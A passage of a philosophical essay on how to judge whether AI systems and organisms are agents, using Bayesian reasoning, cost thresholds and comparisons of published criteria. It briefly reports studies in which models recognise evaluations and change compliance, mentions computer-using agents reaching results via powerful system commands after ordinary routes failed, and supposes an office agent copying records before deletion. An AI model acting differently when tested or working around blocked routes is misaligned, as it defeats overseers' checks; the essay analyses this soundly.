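Unlike Tony, who had learned nothing about latches from text, a language model has learned from an enormous number of descriptions of people wanting things, making plans, changing their minds and explaining why. It can write what an agent would say because those words are likely, whether or not it has any goals. Freire and colleagues describe a version of this difficulty for moral judgement, the "facsimile problem", in which a sensible answer may come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing patterns in the training text.

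Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that a system is an agent and 0.9 that it only imitates one. The system then states that it wants to finish its task. An agent would say this with probability 0.9 and an imitator with probability 0.8. The observer's new probability that it is an agent is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 0.11

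The statement barely changes the odds that the system is an agent, although an agent would very probably make it. Evidence is strong when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that instead of asking, the observer uses a test that an agent passes with probability 0.9 and an imitator with probability 0.1. From the same starting odds, a pass would make the odds that the system is an agent nine times higher.

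| What the observer finds | Probability if it is an agent | Probability if it is an imitator | New probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It states that it wants to finish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| It passes the test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| It fails the test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

Collecting more statements would not help much, because an imitator that produces one sentence about its wishes will probably produce nine more. A second, different kind of test would help far more. If it were as good as the first test and independent of it, passing both would raise the probability to 0.9.

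The figures for the test rest on the assumption that an imitator cannot tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It used probes on the internal activity of six models to distinguish evaluation prompts from those in ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the evaluation more than 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect evaluations better, so the problem may grow as developers build bigger ones.

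As with the maps of mazes, the better check is to change this information and watch the behaviour. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem did this with reasoning models in 2025 and found that changing a model's awareness of being tested changed how much it complied with requests.

Suppose an imitator recognises the test half the time, and passes with probability 0.9 when it does and 0.1 when it doesn't. Its overall chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. If the system passes, the probability that it is an agent rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 0.17, compared with 0.5 if imitators never recognised the test. Recognition could also lead observers to see too little agency, if an agent holds back when it detects a test. Telling tests from ordinary work is a kind of context sensitivity, though a system could do it from superficial features of the wording, as a spam filter does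 with email.

### What each mistake costs

People who overestimate a product's agency may trust it too much or hold it responsible for what its makers did. Timaite and Castelle cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that ascribing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from the people who are accountable. It is less clear that seeing agency leads people to give away private information. Mao and colleagues found that people who trusted the translation tool more were also more willing to disclose personal details to it, but the versions of simple stories that earned higher agency ratings did not reliably make people more willing to do so.

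Under-attribution can also cause practical problems. Someone who thinks of a language-model agent as a text generator may block one route to a result and assume that this is enough. If the system pursues the result flexibly, it may find another route, as some computer-using agents did when they used powerful system commands after the ordinary menus failed. In animal research, under-attribution can lead researchers to overlook an ability for years. It may also do moral harm if an artificial system's agency is of a kind that gives it interests, but that would take a further argument.

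These costs determine how confident one needs to be before acting. Let p be the probability that a system is an agent, O the cost of wrongly treating it as one, and U the cost of wrongly treating it as a mere mechanism. Treating it as an agent has the lower expected cost when

p > O / (O + U)

Suppose the decision is whether to restrict the files a program can reach, in case it pursues a goal in ways nobody intended. The restriction is a small nuisance, so O might be 1 and U might be 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 0.05, so even the observer who has heard only the system's own statement should impose the restriction. If the decision is whether a company may blame its software for a loss, the values might be reversed, with O at 20 and U at 1. The threshold is then about 0.95, and the probability that a system is an agent is still well below that after it has passed one good test.

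Macrine describes similar reasoning in evolutionary accounts of why people detect agents so readily. Running from a bush that the wind has moved uses a little energy, while ignoring a hidden predator can be fatal, so running is sensible even when a predator is unlikely. Likewise, an observer can take precautions against a system without believing that it has goals.

### Guarding against both

Most of the safeguards involve making decisions before seeing the results. Suppose an office agent copies a folder to another disk shortly before a scheduled deletion, and an observer thinks it is trying to save the records. A rival explanation is that it copies folders whenever it reads about a deletion, because careful administrators do that in its training text. Both explanations predict the copying she has already seen. Before running more trials, she should write down where their predictions differ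 and roughly how likely each result would be under each explanation.

She can then design controls. In one trial, the deletion notice concerns records that already have a safe copy. An agent that wants to save the records has no reason to make another copy, but one that reacts to the word "deletion" will probably make one anyway. In a second trial, the text never mentions deletion, and the agent can learn only from experience that files in a certain folder disappear overnight. Here, copying would be expected only if the agent wants to save the files. She should also vary the wording, check whether the agent treats the trials as a test, and give people the same task with the same instructions. She could compare the agent with a simple script that copies folders when it reads certain words, because passing a trial that the script also passes is no evidence of a goal.

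Finally, she should state what results would make her withdraw the attribution. For example, if the agent copies records that are already safe as often as records that aren't, she will stop saying that it is trying to save them. Her sceptical colleague should do the same, because the trials cannot test his view if he would explain every possible result as imitation.

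## Should the criteria yield one verdict or a profile?

Even careful trials may give a mixed result. Suppose the office agent ignores records that already have a safe copy, and learns from experience to rescue files from the folder that empties overnight. The observer has good evidence that it responds to what its actions achieve, but no evidence that losing the records would be bad for it. She could conclude that it isn't an agent because it lacks something agency requires, or she could report how it does on each criterion and give no overall verdict.

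### How the criteria come apart

The table applies the three criteria to eight cases. The delivery robot is the imaginary one that learned to avoid vibration. "Not established" means that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to decide.

| Case | Normative self-maintenance | Context sensitivity | Intervention sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No: it sustains itself but doesn't regulate how | No: draughts change it, but its changes don't help it last | No |
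| Thermostat | No: a person sets its standard | Very little: it responds to one variable | Depends on where the system is bounded: not alone, but yes together with its designers |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Limited to what its receptors and metabolism register | Limited in one cell; greater if the system is the lineage |
| Digger wasp | Yes, though feeding her young does not sustain her | Yes: what she finds in a nest affects how much food she brings | Some evidence: she delays the next delivery if someone swaps in a larger caterpillar |
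| Rat pressing a lever | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the pressing has become a habit |
| AlphaZero | No: losing costs it nothing | Yes, within the game | Depends on where the system is bounded: the training process would adapt to a new way of winning, but a frozen network generally would not |
| Delivery robot | No: a broken vial costs it nothing | Yes | Yes, for changes it can detect |
| Language-model agent | Not established, and it depends on whether the system is the weights, one run or the task record | Yes, but unevenly | Not established: it adapts to some changes, but nobody seems to have run a full devaluation test |

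The flame and the robot fail different criteria. The flame sustains itself without adjusting anything. The robot has no stake in continuing, even though it adjusts both to new circumstances and to new effects of its actions, so a system's ability to adapt isn't evidence that it has such a stake.

Context sensitivity can occur without intervention sensitivity. A rat may learn to press a lever for food only while a tone is playing, and keep pressing during the tone after the food has become unpleasant. Intervention sensitivity without context sensitivity is harder to imagine, because a system that changes its behaviour when its actions have new effects is already responding to its circumstances.

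### Requiring everything at once

Huerta Castillo (2025), in *Minimal Semiosis and Artificial Agency*, proposes a joint requirement, on which a system must meet every criterion to count as an agent. ("Semiosis" means the production and interpretation of signs.) The work is a preprint that the author deposited in the Zenodo repository, and it reports no data. Its thesis is that no difference of principle separates biological from artificial agency, provided that the artefact has the right organisation. There are four criteria:

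- C1, normative closure: some courses of events count as success or failure for the system itself, relative to its own self-maintenance.
- C2, context-sensitive coupling: the way inputs lead to outputs depends on context, no fixed mapping captures this dependence, and the system uses it to do well as conditions change.
- C3, intervention sensitivity: some interventions on the context cause lasting changes in how the system interprets its situation, not just a passing disturbance.
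- C4, endogenous context reconfiguration: the system can itself change what counts as relevant context, without losing the sensitivity that C3 describes.

Taken literally, C2's requirement that no fixed mapping can describe the system's behaviour excludes every system, since a large enough mapping can describe any behaviour. C2's other requirement, that the system uses context to do well, is more useful.

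Huerta Castillo sets out a procedure for applying the criteria. In outline, the investigator should:

1. List the smallest set of contextual variables, 𝒞, that can describe how the system's perception and action are linked.
2. Work out what counts as success and failure for the system over a chosen period. If there is no such standard, or only one that somebody imposed from outside, the system fails C1.
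3. Vary each contextual variable and compute ρ, the "relational semiotic density". This is the degree to which the system's choice of viable actions depends on context in a stable and detectable way.
4. Apply each permitted intervention. If none causes a lasting change that helps explain the behaviour, the system fails C3.
5. Watch whether the system changes 𝒞 by itself, and compute κ, the "contextual reconfiguration rate". The system fails C4 if κ is negligible, or if the changes destroy its sensitivity to interventions.
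6. Pass the system on C2 if ρ is above a minimum and the dependence on context improves viability.
7. Attribute minimal agency only if the system has passed all four criteria.

Step 2 decides the verdict for most artefacts. A thermostat, AlphaZero and the delivery robot all work to standards that people gave them, so they fail this step however high their ρ and κ are. Huerta Castillo proposes intervention tests to answer the objection that language models only imitate. But if a model can fail only by its developers' or users' standards, step 2 excludes it before those tests begin. The procedure also gives no way to tell a system's own standards from imposed ones, which is the hardest part of the problem.

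The proposal has merit because it specifies results that would lead an investigator to withdraw an attribution of agency, and because it separates agency from performance. A larger model that scores better on its tasks does not count as more of an agent unless ρ or κ also rises and the change holds up under intervention.

### Two quantities without formulas

Huerta Castillo describes ρ and κ in words but gives no formula for either, and different formulas could rank systems differently. Suppose one system's actions depend completely on a single yes-or-no feature, which gives 1 bit of mutual information between context and action. Another system's actions depend slightly on ten features, which together give 0.5 bits. The first system scores higher if ρ measures bits, but the second scores higher if ρ counts relevant features. Huerta Castillo also gives no thresholds, so two investigators could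 agree on every observation and still disagree about whether a system passed.

A further difficulty is that κ depends on when the investigator lists the contextual variables. If she lists them before any vials break, she will leave out vibration. When the delivery robot later starts to take account of vibration, she will say that it has changed its own context, and κ will be above zero. If she instead makes the list after watching the robot for a month, she will include vibration. The robot will then seem only to respond to a variable already on the list, and κ may be zero.

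Step 3 is also puzzling, because Huerta Castillo says to vary each variable "without intervention", but an investigator who varies something from outside is intervening. If the idea is to wait for the variables to change naturally, ρ would depend on the kind of records that made a useless lamp look good at attracting moths.

C3 requires the effects of an intervention to last, which fits simple organisms badly. If someone suddenly adds sugar and then keeps the level steady, *E. coli* tumbles less for a while and then returns to its usual behaviour. The bacterium finds food through this response, even though it is temporary. However, heat that permanently damaged the bacterium's receptors would cause a lasting change in its behaviour, and a matching change in its prospects, without any adaptation.

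It is also unclear whether C4 is compulsory. The procedure requires it, but in replying to objections Huerta Castillo reserves it for stronger claims and says that a system could qualify within a limited domain by passing only C1 to C3. An individual bacterium, for example, would probably fail if C4 were compulsory. A definition of minimal agency could exclude bacteria, but the exclusion would need a defence.

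### Does the order of events reveal an agent?

The first of Huerta Castillo's three groups of predictions is the easiest to test. If context shapes how a system interprets things, exposure to context P before context Q should affect it differently from the reverse order. An experimenter would give a system the same tasks and stimuli in both orders, compare ρ and the patterns of interpretation, and check whether any difference persisted after further interventions. The idea comes from quantum cognition, a field that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model cases in which the order of questions affects people's answers. Huerta Castillo does not claim that agents must be quantum systems in a physical sense.

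Order effects are too common to identify agents. If you start from 5 on a pocket calculator, doubling and then adding 3 gives 13, while adding 3 and then doubling gives 16. Almost anything with a memory can behave like this. Some excellent reasoners, moreover, would show no order effect, because perfect updating by Bayes' rule leads to the same probabilities whichever piece of evidence comes first.

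Huerta Castillo anticipates part of this problem by excluding order effects that "simple learning-history artefacts" can fully explain. But in a system that learns, an order effect is an effect of its history. Without a way to tell artefacts from genuine cases, almost any result could count for or against the prediction.

The other predictions concern κ. Huerta Castillo expects some systems to undergo an "interpretive phase transition", in which κ keeps accelerating as they reorganise their own context. Such systems would create new ways of dividing up their circumstances instead of choosing among existing ones. No one can test for an acceleration in κ until someone decides how to measure it.

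### Grading agency

The main alternative is to describe how much of each property a system has. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness begins with states that a system seeks out or maintains in many situations, so that attributing the goal helps to predict what it does. At a higher level, the system chooses actions by the value of their likely outcomes, which devaluation experiments can test.
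- Autonomy begins with the ability to start acting without a prompt, and increases as the system relies more on learning and less on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning begins with having learned that some things are worth getting because of what they lead to later, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung thinks that having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

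A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. A single score would make her seem less of an agent in general, whereas a profile would show that only her efficacy is reduced.

Dung allows one system to count as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs are therefore impossible to rank. A bacterium affects the physical world directly but doesn't plan, while a program that has learned to play a video game plans a little but affects only a virtual world. If the five dimensions were independent and there were no ties, the probability that one of two randomly chosen systems outranked the other would be

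2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

The dimensions are probably not independent. For example, all organisms have at least a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so more pairs may be comparable than if the dimensions were independent.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, propose eight criteria for a different purpose. They want to show that an organism as a whole can cause things, against three doubts: that the real causes are all at the level of particles, that they are in some part of the organism, or that they are in its surroundings. Each criterion helps to answer at least one of these:

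- An agent must be thermodynamically distinct from its environment, as a cell is because of its membrane, and must persist through time.
- It must have activity of its own, so that outside events influence what it does without dictating it.
- Its parts must be so integrated that no single part determines the behaviour. In *E. coli*, for example, the metabolic state of the cell constantly modifies the pathway from receptor to flagellum.
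- The laws governing its smallest parts must leave some outcomes open, and its behaviour must depend on larger patterns that many arrangements of those parts could produce. A neuron often fires whenever it receives enough signals within a certain time, regardless of their exact timing.
- Its history must have given these patterns a meaning, and the meaning must concern the whole organism. Food is good for the bacterium, not for its receptors.

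Potter and Mitchell call every criterion necessary but a matter of degree, which leaves open how much of each is enough. Some criteria also barely distinguish agents from other things. By their own account, microscopic indeterminacy affects every physical system, so rocks have it too. A computer's memory satisfies the condition about larger patterns, since many arrangements of electrons can store the same digit. The criteria about history and the good of the whole best distinguish organisms from machines, although Potter and Mitchell do not say that only organisms could meet them.

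### What a profile can reveal, and what it can hide

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, shows why the combination of properties can matter more than a single verdict. One example is a program that learns to recommend videos that keep people watching. Crook rates it high on goal-directedness and structural coherence (how well its parts work together), and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It rates low to moderate on autonomy and temporal coherence (how well it coordinates earlier and later actions), and very low on embodiment and reflection on its goals. Crook compares this profile with those of a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot, though the ratings are rough estimates.

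People recognise agents largely by embodiment, self-started movement, visible pursuit of goals and continuity over time. A growling dog shows all of these, so a runner slows down or takes another route. The recommender shows few of them, but its learning and flexibility can still make it hard to deal with. If its aim conflicts with what a user wants on reflection, such as getting enough sleep, the user may not realise they need to guard against it. Crook uses this mismatch between the recommender's outward signs and its abilities to help explain digital addiction, and the explanation works whether or not the recommender is an agent in the full sense.

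However, a profile includes only what its author chose to measure. Dung has no dimension for self-maintenance, so a system that must maintain itself to continue existing can have the same profile as one that doesn't. Crook includes self-maintenance as one of five ideas that make up embodiment, one of his eight dimensions, but for Potter and Mitchell it is central to several criteria. A reader who saw only the charts might not notice how little some of them reflect self-maintenance, the property at the centre of the dispute.

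### Commitment as a higher bar

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) sets a much stricter standard because it is mainly about whether language models can be morally responsible. Keshet argues that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which has two parts. First, the agent's thoughts must be about something for the agent itself, not only for an interpreter. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned. Second, the agent must take its actions as its own, as a person does when she recognises that she has broken a promise. Harming someone during an epileptic seizure expresses no such commitment.

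Keshet rightly argues that randomness does not make a system the author of what it produces. Software often picks a language model's next token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, which may look like choosing. Keshet's point rebuts only this one bad argument for agency. The question of whether the model has commitments remains even when the software always picks the most probable token.

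Keshet also stresses that a learned mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises these models. As with C2, that cannot exclude them, because a mapping could characterise a person too. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a model's words have meaning only for the people who use them. For this claim, Keshet draws on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get a meaning of their own if connected only to other symbols. Functionalists reject Searle's argument, so the claim remains in dispute.

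Even if Keshet's argument succeeds, it does not show that language models lack every kind of agency, although Keshet sometimes writes as if it did. A bacterium would fail the same test, because it does not make promises. Keshet's minimum for agency is a version of acting for reasons, which is close to the upper end of Dung's fifth dimension and which Dung treats as one way of having more agency. The two views may be compatible, because responsible agency could be an especially demanding kind of agency.

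### Architecture and behaviour

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, gives a reason for wanting a verdict. Philosophers usually ask whether a particular movement is an action, for example whether someone kicked deliberately or a doctor set off a knee reflex, and they assume that the person is an agent. With an artificial system, we first have to ask whether it can act at all. If the office agent deletes a file, we need some answer to that question before we can say whether the deletion was something it did or something that happened to it. But Wong adds that deciding whether a system can act requires some idea of which of its behaviours could be actions, so investigators have to work on both questions together.

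Wong distinguishes two ways of investigating agency. In the architectural approach, researchers start with clear examples of agents, find out how they are organised, and look for the same features elsewhere. In the behavioural approach, they work like a field biologist who meets a new species and can only watch and interact with it. Wong proposes using both approaches on artificial systems.

Architectural and behavioural approaches can each correct a weakness in the other. The results of an architectural approach depend on which agents one starts with. Philosophers who started with healthy adult humans concluded that agents need reason, and someone who starts with bacteria will probably conclude that they need self-maintenance. A behavioural approach depends less on familiar examples, but it can't distinguish a thinker from Block's lookup machine.

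Wong's distinction also helps explain the mixed results in the table. Self-maintenance depends mostly on architecture, while evidence for the other two criteria comes mainly from behaviour. The delivery robot does well on behaviour but badly on architecture, and more observations of its deliveries would not remove that conflict because they would not change how the robot is organised.

### Combining the scores

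Turning a profile into a verdict requires a rule for combining the scores, and the rule can matter as much as the scores. Suppose we give a bacterium 1 for self-maintenance and 0.3 for each of the other two criteria, and the delivery robot 0 for self-maintenance and 0.9 for each of the others. The robot ranks higher if we average the scores (0.6 to 0.53), but the bacterium ranks higher if we use each system's lowest score (0.3 to 0).

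| Rule | Bacterium | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Average with self-maintenance counted twice | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Lowest of the three | 0.30 | 0 |

The main attraction of a joint requirement is that, like the last rule, it doesn't let excellence on one criterion make up for the absence of another. A company can't turn its product into an agent by making it more fluent, nor does a flame become one by burning longer.

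Requiring a system to pass every test also makes false positives rarer when the tests are imperfect. Suppose each of four tests gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A system that lacks all four properties passes all four tests with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. One that lacks a single property passes them all with probability 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 0.10. But a system with all four properties passes them all with probability only 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so investigators who ran each test once would miss more than half of the agents.

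### Does a joint requirement make life a condition by definition?

Organisms are the only clear examples so far of systems that regulate themselves in order to go on existing. If agency requires this, we can rule out a chess program without testing it, however well it plays. Dung thinks an account of agency should not rule out artificial agents in advance, because it then could not describe how artificial systems differ in ways relevant to agency.

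However, a profile that is useful for comparing machines may not be a profile of agency. Engineers could rate chess programs and recommenders on planning, learning and efficacy, and call the result a profile of abilities.

Defenders of a joint requirement can also say that it concerns how a system is organised, not whether the system contains carbon or has ancestors. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, which might be synthetic, and asks what organisation and materials the second would need. If someone built such a system in a laboratory, it would be both an artefact and an agent. Huerta Castillo's first criterion also leaves this possibility open.

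An artefact that met the requirement might well count as alive, so agency and life would remain closely linked. This is objectionable only if supporters of the requirement simply stipulate the link, but they defend it with the argument from precariousness, which critics can dispute. The requirement would be much harder to defend if they responded to each new self-maintaining machine by adding a condition that only organisms could meet.

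### Where to put a threshold

Accounts that grade agency still set thresholds. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, and Potter and Mitchell call each of their eight criteria necessary. These accounts therefore differ from Huerta Castillo's partly over how high the minimum should be. Dung's minimum is low enough for a chess program to meet, even though the program has no stake in winning.

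A threshold is easiest to defend where it marks a difference in kind. A flame does nothing to regulate its supply of fuel, while a bacterium does at least something, so a line between no regulation and some is better than a line at any particular amount. Some cases will still be borderline, such as simulated patterns that rebuild themselves after damage but need no food. Context sensitivity has no similar difference in kind. A thermostat responds to one variable, a bacterium to several and a wasp to many more, so a minimum number would be a convention, like a voting age.

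Whether a system regulates itself to stay in existence can usually be answered yes or no, but context sensitivity and intervention sensitivity are better reported as degrees, along with the changes that investigators tested.

How much a verdict matters depends on what it is used for. Someone deciding which files an office agent may open needs to know how far ahead it plans, what it can affect, and whether it looks for another route when one is blocked. Whether it has a stake in anything matters little for that decision. A biologist comparing a wasp with a bacterium will also learn more from a profile than from a verdict, since both may meet the same minimum standard for agency.

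A philosopher asking whether a goal is a system's own needs a verdict on self-maintenance, or on whatever else she thinks makes it so, because high scores on other criteria can't make up for failing that one. A court deciding whether it can blame a system also needs a yes or no, but a requirement like Keshet's is more relevant to blame than one a bacterium could meet. Either way, investigators should publish the separate results and the rule they used to combine them, so that someone who prefers another rule can apply it to the same evidence.
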